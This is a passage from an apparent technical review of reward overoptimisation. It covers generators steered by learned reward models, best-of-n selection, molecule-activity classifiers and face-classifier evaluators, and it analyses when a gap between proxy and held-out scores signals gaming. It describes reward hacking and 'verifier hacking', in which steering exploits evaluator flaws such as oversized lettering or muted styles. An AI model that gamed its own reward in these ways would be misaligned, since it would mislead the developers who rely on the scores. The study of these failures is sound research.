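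Late in training, the generator steered with DiT-Reward followed prompts less well than the one steered with HPSv3, despite its higher overall score. Averaged across the run, it scored about 0.1 points lower on both judges' alignment scores and about 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on quality, realism and detail. Someone who cared most about getting the requested objects might therefore prefer the generator steered with HPSv3.

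Artefacts were visible in both runs at around step 1020, a point Yang and colleagues chose by looking at the images, not from a threshold in the judges' scores. Faces and objects had become rigid and front-facing, invented details had accumulated, and the images had converged on styles that the reward models favoured. HPSv3 pushed the generator towards excessive colour and contrast, while DiT-Reward tended to push it towards muted colours and unrequested faces. The judges' instructions covered artefacts and plausibility, so some of these faults could lower their scores. But the judges, like PickScore, scored each image separately, so they could not detect a loss of variety.

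### When the downturn depends on the measure

Wang and colleagues' tests of their fine-tuning method, GDRO, illustrate how much the findings depend on the choice of held-out measure. For comparison, they also steered the image generator FLUX.1 with Flow-GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that produced the oversized lettering described earlier. One task used the same text-reading reward, and the other used GenEval, which tests whether the image contains the requested objects with the right colours, numbers and positions. They then applied UnifiedReward, a learned evaluator that scores prompt alignment, coherence and style from 1 to 5.

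| Task and version | Task reward (proxy) | Alignment | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, unsteered | 0.584 | 3.257 | 3.762 | 3.258 | 0.449 |
| Text, Flow-GRPO step 160 | 0.871 | 3.288 | 3.734 | 3.177 | 0.548 |
| Text, Flow-GRPO step 400 | 0.954 | 3.116 | 3.714 | 3.053 | 0.481 |
| Objects, unsteered | 0.618 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 | 0.465 |
| Objects, Flow-GRPO step 680 | 0.852 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 | 0.476 |
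| Objects, Flow-GRPO step 920 | 0.893 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 | 0.464 |

On the text task, alignment rose at first because more accurate lettering made the images match their prompts better, but the gain disappeared as the lettering came to dominate the picture. Coherence and style were already lower at step 160. They showed no early rise, presumably because improving them did not increase the text reward.

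On the object task, the alignment score rose throughout, even as the images lost most of their detail and came to look like flat drawings. GenEval's prompts are short descriptions, such as two objects with their colours. A simple drawing of those objects fully satisfies the prompt, so holding out only the alignment score would not have revealed the loss of detail.

Wang and colleagues also asked 21 people to choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts from the text task. One image came from the unsteered generator, two from Flow-GRPO at text rewards of 0.87 and 0.95, and one from GDRO at 0.87.

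| Version | Best text | Best match to prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among steered versions | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The first part of the rise in the text reward probably reflected better text, since participants rarely thought the unsteered generator's text was best. They mostly didn't notice the later part. They usually called the three steered versions a tie for text accuracy, although one scored 0.95 on the reward and the other two scored 0.87.

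Participants also judged Flow-GRPO less favorably than UnifiedReward did. At a text reward of 0.87, UnifiedReward gave Flow-GRPO a slightly higher alignment score than the unsteered generator or GDRO, but participants chose it less often than either. The voting format may explain part of this difference, because the two Flow-GRPO versions had similar faults and merits and may have split the votes of people who liked that style. Together, the two versions received 26.4% of the votes for matching the prompt, almost the same as the unsteered generator, but only 26.0% of the votes for quality, compared with the unsteered generator's 33.1%. The study is good evidence that the heavily steered version was worse than the others, but weaker evidence that quality had already dropped at a text reward of 0.87.

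The corrected score that Wang and colleagues proposed is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $\hat{u}$ is an average of UnifiedReward's scores. On the text task, the corrected score peaks at 0.548 and falls to 0.481 by step 400. That fall depends on subtracting 3, which they chose because most averages lie between 3 and 4. Between the two checkpoints, $\hat{u}$ drops by only about 3%, from 3.40 to 3.29, but $\hat{u}-3$ drops by about a quarter. If one multiplied the reward by $\hat{u}$ itself, the result would rise from 2.96 to 3.14, and there would be no downturn.

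For the object task, the researchers left alignment out of the average because it rose along with the gaming. This was reasonable given the images they had seen, but it determined the result. The corrected score falls from 0.476 at step 680 to 0.464 at step 920, whereas the same formula with alignment included gives about 0.507 and 0.509. The corrected score therefore summarises a flaw the researchers had already identified, and they could not have used it to discover that flaw.

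The noise searches by Ma and colleagues raise the same problem without fine-tuning. They generated images for ImageNet categories and increased the steering strength by trying more starting noises for each image. They scored the results with a classifier based on CLIP or DINO (another pretrained image network) and kept the one it assigned most strongly to the requested category. They then evaluated the kept images with the Inception Score, which is high when a third network can classify images confidently.

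The Inception Score improved, so the gain carried over to a network that had not guided the search. But the images also became much less varied. Neither classifier's scores could reflect this because each classifier scored images separately, and the Inception Score could still improve because it does not measure variety within a category. Ma and colleagues point to the Fréchet Inception Distance, which accounts for variety by comparing the statistics of a whole set of generated images with those of real ones.

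The paper calls the effect "verifier hacking" and attributes part of it to searching freely among all possible starting noises. Its search among neighbouring noises should take longer to find images that exploit the classifier. The paper also tries combining several image evaluators, but this has its own problems.

### What the curves have in common

In all of these experiments, the proxy's score eventually overstated the quality of the outputs. In most of them, moderate steering also improved at least one measure that had not guided it. This is a reason to steer less or use a better proxy rather than abandon steering. The safe amount of steering does not carry over from one experiment to another, because the generators, rewards, training settings and units differ. A worked example had a peak at 4 nats, while one image experiment showed artefacts near step 1020 and another had a lower corrected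 score by step 400.

In the simulations, the gold score is true quality, so it must fall when true quality falls. Other held-out scores may not. Detecting the downturn on GDRO's object task required measures of coherence and style, because alignment kept rising, and the noise searches required a measure of variety. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash assessed a wider range of qualities, and their scores peaked without anyone telling them which fault to look for, but people had to look at the images to identify the faults. PickScore also stalled or fell in the long runs with DiNa-LRM, but nobody has shown that the added people or the anime style caused this.

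## Does a gap between the two scores prove gaming?

A gap between the two scores does not prove gaming. After steering, the proxy's score is usually higher than the held-out evaluator's, even if steering exploits no weakness in the proxy. Steering favours outputs with high proxy scores, and some of those scores are high by chance. A gap can also appear because the held-out evaluator measures a different quality. Before inferring gaming, researchers need to know how large a gap to expect without it.

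### Regression to the mean

This effect of luck is known as regression to the mean. The output with the highest proxy score usually does worse on a second evaluator, just as the top student in one exam usually does a little worse in the next. A simple model gives the expected size of the drop.

Suppose each output has a true quality $Q$, and the proxy's score is $P = Q + E$, where the error $E$ is independent of quality. Measure both from their averages for the unsteered model, so that each averages zero. If $Q$ and $E$ are normally distributed, the best prediction of quality from the proxy's score is a straight line, $bP$. The slope must leave a remainder, $Q - bP$, that is uncorrelated with $P$, because otherwise a different slope would predict better. This gives

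$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q, P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The covariance of $Q$ with $Q + E$ is just the variance of $Q$, since $E$ is independent. The average quality of outputs that score $p$ on the proxy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P = p] = p \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in proxy scores that comes from real differences in quality. If that share is 80%, outputs that score 5 points above the mean are, on average, 4 points above it in real quality. Gao and colleagues give the same formula and prove that it also holds approximately when the error is not normally distributed but stays within a narrow range.

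Suppose a held-out evaluator scores the same output as $H = Q + E'$. If its error $E'$ is independent of both quality and the proxy's error, $E'$ still averages zero among the selected outputs, so their average held-out score equals their average quality.

For example, suppose that quality and each evaluator's error all have variance 1. Proxy scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of best-of-100 scores about 3.55 on the proxy. Half of the variance in proxy scores comes from quality, so the winner's true quality and held-out score both average about 1.77.

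| n | Proxy score | Held-out score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The gap grows from 1.09 to 2.72, yet every increase in n produces a better winner. A developer who stopped at n = 10 because the scores had parted would have given up a real improvement. (The held-out score matches true quality here only because the two evaluators' errors are independent. Correlated errors would raise it.)

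Half of the rise in the proxy's score comes from error, which counts as gaming only on a definition so broad that any use of an imperfect proxy would count too. When people infer gaming from a gap, they usually mean that steering has produced a kind of output that the proxy consistently overrates, such as answers with invented links. This example has no such kind of output. Gao and colleagues call the effect in this example "regressional Goodhart", but elsewhere in the same paper they interpret the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the steering exploited the proxy. By their own formula, some of that gap would have appeared even without exploitation.

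### Patterns that go beyond regression to the mean

Under the formula, average quality always rises with the proxy's score, so the formula alone cannot explain a held-out score that falls while the proxy's score rises. Gao and colleagues saw their gold scores rise and then fall, and concluded that either the proxy's errors have a different distribution from the one in the formula or some other mechanism is at work.

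Rare but very large proxy errors are enough to make average quality fall as n grows. Suppose the proxy scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right and gives the remaining one 10 extra points, regardless of its quality. With n = 10, the sample seldom contains an overrated output, and the winner's average quality is about 1.52. With n = 100, it rises to about 2.27. With n = 1,000, an overrated output appears and wins 63% of the time, and average quality drops to about 1.37. A held-out evaluator without this fault would show the drop.

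The second warning sign is a held-out score below the average for unsteered outputs with the same proxy score. Researchers can estimate this average by scoring a large sample of unsteered outputs with both evaluators. In the best-of-100 example, unsteered outputs that score 3.55 on the proxy average 1.77 on the held-out evaluator. If a fine-tuned model's outputs also scored 3.55 on the proxy but averaged 0.8 on the held-out evaluator, regression to the mean could not explain the shortfall. Fine-tuning would have produced outputs whose scores no longer follow the relation found in unsteered outputs.

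This comparison cannot expose a problem in best-of-n itself, which selects among unsteered outputs by proxy score alone. For a given prompt, the winners with a given proxy score are a random sample of the unsteered outputs with that score, so their held-out scores will match the baseline by construction. Any outputs that the proxy badly overrates are already in the baseline, provided the sample is large enough to include them. For best-of-n, one has to check whether held-out scores fall as n grows.

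For the same reason, best-of-n is a convenient baseline for other methods. A researcher can choose n so that the selected outputs' proxy scores match those of a fine-tuned model, then compare held-out scores. The larger early gap that Gao and colleagues found with reinforcement learning suggests that reinforcement learning was at first doing more than picking outputs that happened to score well.

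### The dispute over molecule design

Drug researchers have disagreed about how to interpret a gap in their own field. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, steered three generators towards molecules that a classifier predicted would be active against a target protein. They studied three proteins, known as EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, with data from ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory results. For each protein, they split the data in half, with the same proportion of active molecules in both halves, and trained three classifiers:

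- an optimisation classifier, trained on one half of the data, which supplied the score for steering;
- a model-control classifier, trained on the same half with a different random seed;
- a data-control classifier, trained on the other half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. The three generators were a genetic algorithm that mutated and recombined molecules, a neural network that wrote molecules as strings of characters and was trained on its own best outputs, and a method that searched a numerical space in which each point represented a molecule.

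With all three generators and all three proteins, the optimisation score rose above both control scores, and the data-control score sometimes stalled or fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the optimisation classifier. The gap with the model-control score suggested quirks of one particular forest, and the larger gap with the data-control score suggested quirks of the data as well. The generated molecules also resembled the molecules in the optimisation classifier's half of the data more than those in the other half. They advised stopping the steering once the control scores stop rising.

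In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) objected that this conclusion relied on the untested assumption that ordinary molecules with high optimisation scores would also get high control scores. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but classifiers with similar accuracy over a whole dataset can still disagree about the few highest-scoring molecules.

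To test the assumption, Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset before training any classifier, then split the remaining 90% in half as before. They also expanded this held-out set tenfold by generating close chemical relatives of its molecules. They did not need to know whether these relatives were active, since they were only comparing the classifiers' scores.

The gap was already present in all three datasets, where the average difference between the optimisation and data-control scores grew with the optimisation score and reached about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. For EGFR, the best of these molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data-control scores below 0.2. A generator that raised the optimisation score by proposing more molecules like these would leave the data-control score near 0.2 without exploiting anything new.

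The datasets were small, which probably explains much of the disagreement. They contained 842 molecules for EGFR, 667 for JAK2 and 842 for DRD2, of which only 40, 140 and 59 were active. After Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of the EGFR data, each half had about 18 active molecules. A forest trained on one set of 18 can learn to recognise similar molecules, while a forest trained on a different 18 may give those same molecules low scores. The resemblance to one half of the data has a similar explanation. For EGFR and DRD2, the set-aside molecules with the highest optimisation scores also resembled the optimisation classifier's half much more than the other half, although no generator had produced them.

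### How the tolerance intervals work

A gap among ordinary molecules does not show that it is large enough to account for the gap during steering. Langevin and colleagues checked this by working out what control scores to expect if the relation between the classifiers stayed the same:

1. Score the set-aside molecules with the optimisation classifier and a control classifier.
2. Divide the range of optimisation scores into 25 equal bins, and record the control scores of the molecules in each bin.
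3. At a chosen point during steering, take the optimisation score of each generated molecule.
4. For each of those scores, draw 10 control scores at random from the matching bin.
5. Pool all the draws and find the range that contains 95% of them. This is the tolerance interval.
6. Compare the generated molecules' actual control scores with the interval, and repeat at other points in the run.

Suppose a generated molecule has an optimisation score of 0.55, and the set-aside molecules in that bin have control scores between 0.05 and 0.25. A control score of 0.15 for the generated molecule is within that range, so it is unremarkable despite the gap of 0.4. A control score of 0.01 is below the range and would suggest that the generator has found something new.

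The control scores did not fall below the intervals on any of the three datasets. This result supports Langevin and colleagues' claim that the initial disagreement between classifiers cannot be ruled out as the full explanation for what Renz and colleagues saw. They also say at one point that the disagreement "explain[s] by itself" those observations, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. They concede that the generators may still have exploited biases.

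The intervals would have missed a fair amount of exploitation. They contain 95% of individual scores, but the control scores plotted against them were averages over many molecules, which vary much less. In the best-of-100 example, among outputs that score 3.55 on the proxy, 95% of individual held-out scores lie between about −0.6 and 4.2, while the average of 200 such outputs should lie between about 1.6 and 1.9. An average of 0.5 would be clear evidence of a problem, even though it is well within the range for individual scores.

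The baseline also has few molecules with high scores, the range that matters most. A tenth of the EGFR data is only about 84 molecules, and chemically related molecules are not independent evidence. If steering pushes the optimisation score above every score in the set-aside sample, the method has no bin to draw from.

### What happened when the classifiers agreed

Langevin and colleagues also ran the generators with classifiers that agreed before steering began. In one test, they sorted molecules with measured activity against another protein, ALDH1, into 64 pairs with similar structures. They put one molecule from each pair in each half of the data, so the halves were nearly alike. In the other test, they used the JAK2 data again, but with forests of 200 trees instead of 100 and at least three training examples at the end of each branch instead of one. These changes make a forest less likely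 to base a prediction on a single molecule.

In both tests, the control scores stayed close to the optimisation score throughout steering. This is good evidence that a generator does not inevitably make two classifiers' scores diverge. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original gap, because Langevin and colleagues also changed the starting molecules. Renz and colleagues had started their generators from a random subset of ChEMBL, while the new runs started from the set-aside molecules, which came from the same source as the classifiers' training data. Starting closer to the training data could reduce the gap too. Matching the two halves also makes the check less demanding, because classifiers trained on nearly identical molecules tend to make the same mistakes.

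Neither side's evidence gives a reason to trust the optimisation score. Langevin and colleagues blame the classifiers rather than the generators, which matters when deciding which to improve. But a chemist whose molecules score 0.55 still has less reason for optimism if a comparable classifier scores them at 0.15. The advice to stop optimising once the control scores stop rising also still holds, at least as a precaution, because regression to the mean alone should slow the rise rather than end it.

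Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, observe that the two studies left no consensus, and offer a theory of where the overstatement comes from. Let $\hat f$ be the predictor trained on the available data, $f_\infty$ the predictor that the same method would produce with unlimited data, and $f^*$ the true property. For any generated molecule,

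$$\hat f - f^* = (\hat f - f_\infty) + (f_\infty - f^*)$$

The difference $\hat f - f_\infty$, averaged over the generated molecules, is the part of the overstatement that comes from using a limited dataset and using it both to steer and to evaluate. It shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of molecules in the dataset. The difference $f_\infty - f^*$ arises because this type of predictor cannot represent the true property exactly. More data of the same kind does not remove this difference, which tends to grow as the generated molecules become less like the data.

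A data-control classifier can reveal only the part of the proxy's error that comes from limited data, because it is the same type of predictor and is equally unable to represent the truth. Kajino and colleagues show that it measures even this part poorly. In ordinary machine learning, researchers use the test set to calculate an average, whose random errors cancel over repeated splits, but here they use the second half of the data to train another predictor, whose errors need not cancel. The resulting bias is of order $1/N$, the same as the quantity they are trying to measure. For example, if a classifier trained on a small half gives low scores to anything unfamiliar, the gap will exaggerate the proxy's error.

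Kajino and colleagues recommend a bootstrap. Researchers resample the original dataset with replacement to make a new one of the same size, $N$, and train a new predictor and a new generator on it. They then score the new generator's molecules with both the new predictor and the original one. The average difference over many repetitions (Kajino and colleagues used 20) estimates how much a predictor overstates the results of steering against it. The error of this estimate shrinks as $1/N^2$, but the method requires training a new generator for each repetition.

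To measure both parts of the overstatement, Kajino and colleagues treated an existing predictor of activity against another protein, CCR5, as the truth. With 128 training molecules, the part due to the type of predictor was about twice the part due to limited data. The bootstrap underestimated the limited-data part but still improved the estimates. Generators trained on different samples were similar to one another, so they had apparently not adapted to the quirks of any particular sample. Kajino and colleagues therefore attribute the limited-data part mainly to the predictor's small training set, not to the reuse of that set. The two scores thus differed with little sign that steering had exploited the particular dataset, although the study involved only one simulated truth and a generator that made molecules in a single reaction step.

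### When the evaluators measure different qualities

Unlike the two evaluators discussed so far, evaluators are often meant to measure different things, and then a gap can appear without any gaming. Suppose a developer steers an image generator with a score for prompt match and holds out a score for beauty. The prompt asks for a red bicycle, a blue door, a cat on the saddle and a shop sign. The unsteered generator produces an elegant picture of only a bicycle and a door. After steering, the picture includes all four objects, but fitting them in clutters the composition, so the beauty score falls. The rise in the prompt-match score is still correct, because the picture does match the prompt better.

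The formula for regression to the mean extends to this case. Let each evaluator measure its own quality, with variance 1, and add its own independent error, also with variance 1. If the two qualities have correlation $r$ across unsteered outputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid P = p] = \frac{r\,p}{2}$$

When $r = 1$, the evaluators measure the same quality, and the winner of best-of-100 averages 1.77 on the held-out evaluator, as before. The average is 0.89 when $r = 0.5$, and there is no gain when $r = 0$. When $r = -0.3$, the average is −0.53, and it keeps falling as n grows. In all four cases, prompt match has truly improved by 1.77. So regression to the mean alone cannot explain a held-out score that falls while the proxy's rises, but such a fall does not prove gaming.

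Langevin and colleagues found that many generated molecules were useless as drug candidates even when their classifiers agreed that the molecules were active. The neural network produced repeated tetrazole rings (small rings rich in nitrogen) and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. Such molecules would probably have had a low held-out score for ease of synthesis, but that would not have shown that the predictions of activity were wrong. Langevin and colleagues regard poor chemistry and disagreement between classifiers as largely separate problems.

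Whether a fall of this kind counts as gaming depends on what the proxy is meant to stand for. The giant banners described earlier did have legible words, but producing them was still gaming, because the developers wanted good pictures with legible text and used the score as a proxy for the quality of the whole picture. Someone who wanted only a readable sign might have been satisfied. Developers should decide what they want before they see the results, because afterwards it is tempting to call any unwelcome fall a trade-off.

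### A test that separates the explanations

The three explanations predict different results for outputs with the same proxy score. To tell them apart, a researcher first states which quality the proxy stands for. The researcher then collects unsteered outputs for the same prompts as the steered ones, and pairs each steered output with an unsteered output that has nearly the same proxy score. Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to find unsteered outputs that score highly enough. Finally, the researcher compares the held-out scores within each pair and asks raters who don't know which output was steered to judge both on the quality that the proxy stands for.

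| Explanation | Held-out score of the steered output | Raters' judgement of the proxy's quality |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Same as its unsteered partner | Same |
| Gaming | Usually lower | Worse |
| A new trade-off with another quality | Lower | Same |

In the bicycle example, raters would see pairs of pictures, one steered and one unsteered, with equal prompt-match scores and choose the one that matches the prompt better. If they chose the steered picture about half the time, the proxy would not be biased toward either kind, and a lower beauty score would indicate a trade-off. If they chose the unsteered picture 70% of the time, the proxy would be overrating the steered pictures. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these results easily. The raters have to judge prompt match alone, because choosing the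 picture they liked better would mix prompt match with beauty again.

A trade-off that already exists among unsteered outputs appears in the baseline, where the held-out score stays flat or falls as the proxy score rises, but not as a difference within the pairs. Raters can then judge both qualities on a sample of unsteered outputs to show whether the qualities really conflict or one of the evaluators is misjudging the high scorers. The same ratings are needed when best-of-n is the method under test, because its winners are themselves unsteered outputs and cannot differ systematically from their unsteered partners. In that case, the sign of gaming is that raters' scores for the quality the proxy is meant to measure fall as n grows.

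Without human raters, a researcher can partly distinguish gaming from a trade-off by using two held-out evaluators, one trained on separate data to measure the same quality as the proxy and one that measures a different quality. A shortfall on both suggests gaming, while a shortfall on only the second suggests a trade-off. This is less conclusive than using raters, because an evaluator can also give a low score to a good output that is unlike its training data.

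Strong steering makes the pairs hard to find. In the best-of-100 example, reaching a proxy score of 5.45 by selection alone takes about 10,000 draws per prompt, and a fine-tuned model's outputs may score much higher. In that case, the researcher has to run the test on an earlier saved version of the model, where the two sets of proxy scores still overlap.

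## Does a rise in both scores prove real improvement?

A rise in both scores does not prove that the outputs got better. If both evaluators overrate the same outputs, steering towards a high proxy score favours those outputs, and both scores rise by more than quality does. Researchers have found such misleading held-out scores for image generators, face classifiers and translation systems.

### When the errors are correlated

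In the best-of-100 example, the two evaluators' errors were independent, and the winner averaged 3.55 on the proxy and 1.77 on the held-out evaluator. Suppose instead that the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and everything else is unchanged. The proxy still picks the same winner, so true quality is still 1.77. About 1.77 points of the winner's proxy score are error, and the held-out score includes half of that error on average. The held-out score is therefore about 2.66, which is 0.89 points too high.

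For the general case, let $\sigma_Q$ be the standard deviation of quality, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_{E'}$ the standard deviations of the proxy's and the held-out evaluator's errors, and $\rho$ the correlation between those errors. If the errors are still independent of quality, the straight-line argument used for regression to the mean gives the average overstatement among outputs that score $p$ on the proxy:

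$$\mathbb{E}[H - Q \mid P = p] = p \cdot \frac{\rho\,\sigma_E\,\sigma_{E'}}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

The overstatement grows in proportion to $p$, so stronger steering makes it larger. For the winner of best-of-100, it depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation of errors | Proxy score | Held-out score | True quality | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
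| 0.25 | 3.55 | 2.22 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 3.55 | 3.10 | 1.77 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0 |

When a held-out reward model shares more errors with the proxy, the gap between their scores shrinks and the held-out score becomes a less reliable check. A researcher who takes a small gap as good news will therefore put the most trust in the checks that share the most error with the proxy. A small gap can also mean that the proxy is accurate, and the researcher cannot tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

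How much of the held-out gain is real also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. The real share is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_E\,\sigma_{E'}}$$

which is two-thirds when the correlation is 0.5 and all the variances are 1. If the variance of quality were only 0.25, the real share would be one-third. If all hundred outputs were equally good, the winner would still average 2.51 on the proxy and 1.25 on the held-out evaluator, with no improvement at all. Steering a model whose outputs are already uniformly good is therefore more likely to produce an empty rise in both scores.

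In practice, the evaluators' errors may not be independent of quality, because outputs with more of what the evaluators overrate may be worse overall. If two translation metrics both overweight fluency, and the most fluent candidates are often the least faithful to the source text, steering can raise both scores while the translations get worse.

### Two CLIP models and a panel of raters

In an early example from image generation, *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of making a diffusion model follow a caption. One, CLIP guidance, uses the gradient of CLIP's score for how well the image matches the caption. They trained their own CLIP model on noisy images so that it could score partly generated images.

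The alternative, classifier-free guidance, uses no evaluator. At each step the diffusion model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the caption and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. If $\epsilon(c)$ is the prediction with the caption and $\epsilon(\emptyset)$ the one without, the sampler uses

$$\epsilon(\emptyset) + s\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\emptyset)]$$

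where a value of $s$ above 1 strengthens the caption's influence.

Nichol and colleagues then scored the images with a public CLIP model that had not guided the sampling. At the same image quality, measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, CLIP guidance raised this held-out score much more than classifier-free guidance did. They suspected that CLIP guidance was exploiting weaknesses in the held-out model rather than following captions better, so they tested this with human evaluators.

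Raters saw two images at a time and chose the one that better matched the caption or, in a separate test, the one that looked more like a photograph. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons for each test and converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess.

| Method | Caption match (Elo) | Photorealism (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
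| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

These scores imply that raters would choose classifier-free guidance over CLIP guidance about 62% of the time for caption match and 71% of the time for photorealism. The held-out CLIP score had ranked the two methods the wrong way round. Part of its rise under CLIP guidance was real, since raters would choose CLIP-guided images over unguided ones about 69% of the time for caption match, though only 52% of the time for photorealism. The rest of the rise was large enough to reverse the ranking.

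The two CLIP models differed in size, and only the guiding one was trained on noisy images. But they had the same training objective, and half of the guiding model's main training data came from the public model's dataset. Shared errors are therefore a likely explanation for the disagreement between the CLIP scores and the raters, although the study did not isolate them. Some of the disagreement could also come from differences in the images, since the CLIP scores came from small images at a range of guidance strengths, while raters saw larger images at the strength that earlier raters had liked best for each method.

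### Faces that convince a second classifier

Privacy researchers have long relied on held-out evaluators. A face classifier trained on private photographs may reveal what the people in them look like. To measure how much it reveals, researchers generate images that the classifier assigns to a chosen person, then estimate how many really show that person. They usually do this with a second classifier trained on the same photographs for the same task. The first classifier is the proxy, and the second is the held-out evaluator.

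Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested this practice by counting how often the second classifier assigned a generated image to the intended person when the image did not show that person. For comparison, they paired each natural photograph of a stranger with a random person from the dataset and counted how often the classifier chose that person.

| Proxy and its training photographs | Held-out classifier | Generated images wrongly matched | Natural photographs wrongly matched |
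|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89% | 0.9% |
| ResNet18, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 74% | 0.2% |
| VGG16, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 98% | 0% |

The difference is very large, but the natural photographs are a weak baseline. FaceScrub contains 530 people, so random guessing would match a stranger with the assigned person about 0.2% of the time. The generated images could also share real features with the intended person, such as hair colour or face shape, without being recognisable. Photographs of lookalikes would have made a fairer comparison. The experiment shows that high scores transfer from one classifier to the other, but not how much of this comes from patterns that mean nothing to people.

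Ho and colleagues also describe the wrongly matched images as mathematically equivalent to a known kind of adversarial example, in which an input looks quite different to people but the classifier still gives it the same label. Both terms describe an image that the classifier matches and a perfect judge would reject, so the equivalence is true almost by definition and is weaker evidence than the measured rates.

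A wider survey replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, a multimodal language model that compared each generated image with four real photographs and answered yes or no. In one test, InceptionV3 matched 91% of the images with the intended person, while Gemini matched 28%. Across 23 tests of classifiers without special privacy defences, the second classifier matched between 41% and 99% of the images that Gemini rejected.

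Gemini also makes false matches. It wrongly matched about 4% of non-matching pairs of real FaceScrub photographs, but 23% of generated images that people had judged not to match. In another comparison, with human judgement as the reference, Ho and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 15% for Gemini and 44% for the standard method with a second classifier. The 44% is probably a better guide to the general size of the problem than the 74% to 98% in their main experiment, which may be higher because the samples differed. Even 44% is very high for a check meant to catch false matches.

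Errors on this scale can change which method looks best. According to the second classifier, attacks succeeded 34% of the time against a privacy defence called TL, and about 43% of the time against each of two rivals, RoLSS and TTS. According to Gemini, TL was the weakest of the three, with attacks succeeding 25% of the time, compared with 19% and 18% for the other two.

### Rescoring with an adversarially trained evaluator

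If the second classifier responds to patterns that people can't see, an evaluator less sensitive to those patterns should give different scores. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) generated their own face images and scored each one with two versions of Inception-v3, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Adversarial training adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training images, so the network learns to rely less on faint patterns and more on visible structure.

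Both versions were accurate on natural photographs. On FaceScrub, the ordinary evaluator identified 96.9% of held-out photographs correctly and the adversarially trained one 93.3%. On CelebA, the figures were 91.2% and 83.4%. But the two often disagreed sharply on generated images. The table shows the share of images that each evaluator assigned to the intended person, for proxies trained in different ways.

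| Training of the proxy | FaceScrub, ordinary evaluator | FaceScrub, adversarially trained evaluator | CelebA, ordinary evaluator | CelebA, adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| MixUp (blended pairs of images) | 48.8% | 33.1% | 25.6% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial, milder | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

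The first FaceScrub result fits the explanation that two ordinary classifiers share a sensitivity to invisible patterns, because the apparent success rate fell from 82% to 46% when the evaluator relied less on such patterns. The CelebA result fits less well, because the score rose slightly. The explanation may hold for FaceScrub but not CelebA, or some other difference between the evaluators may account for the FaceScrub result.

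When the proxy had also been adversarially trained, the adversarially trained evaluator gave much higher scores than the ordinary one. Smith and colleagues think the ordinary evaluator failed because it misses facial structure that a person would see. They may be right, but two adversarially trained networks may also share weaknesses, as two ordinary networks do, and that could produce the same result. The score rose most for the stronger FaceScrub proxy, whose training used misleading changes of the same maximum size as the evaluator's.

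Another of their measurements gives only limited support to either interpretation. They calculated the distance between the generated images and the person's real photographs in the internal representation of FaceNet, a face-recognition network, where a smaller distance means a closer match. On FaceScrub the distance was 0.806 for the ordinary proxy, 0.758 for the one with milder adversarial training and 0.849 for the one with stronger training. By this measure, the match improved modestly with milder training and worsened modestly with stronger training, yet the adversarially trained evaluator's score roughly doubled in both cases. Smith and colleagues sensibly treat neither Inception evaluator as the truth. The evaluators' disagreement shows that the measured success rate depends heavily on how the evaluator was trained, and people would need to rate the images to decide which evaluator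 was closer to the truth.

### Selecting translations with one metric and scoring with the rest

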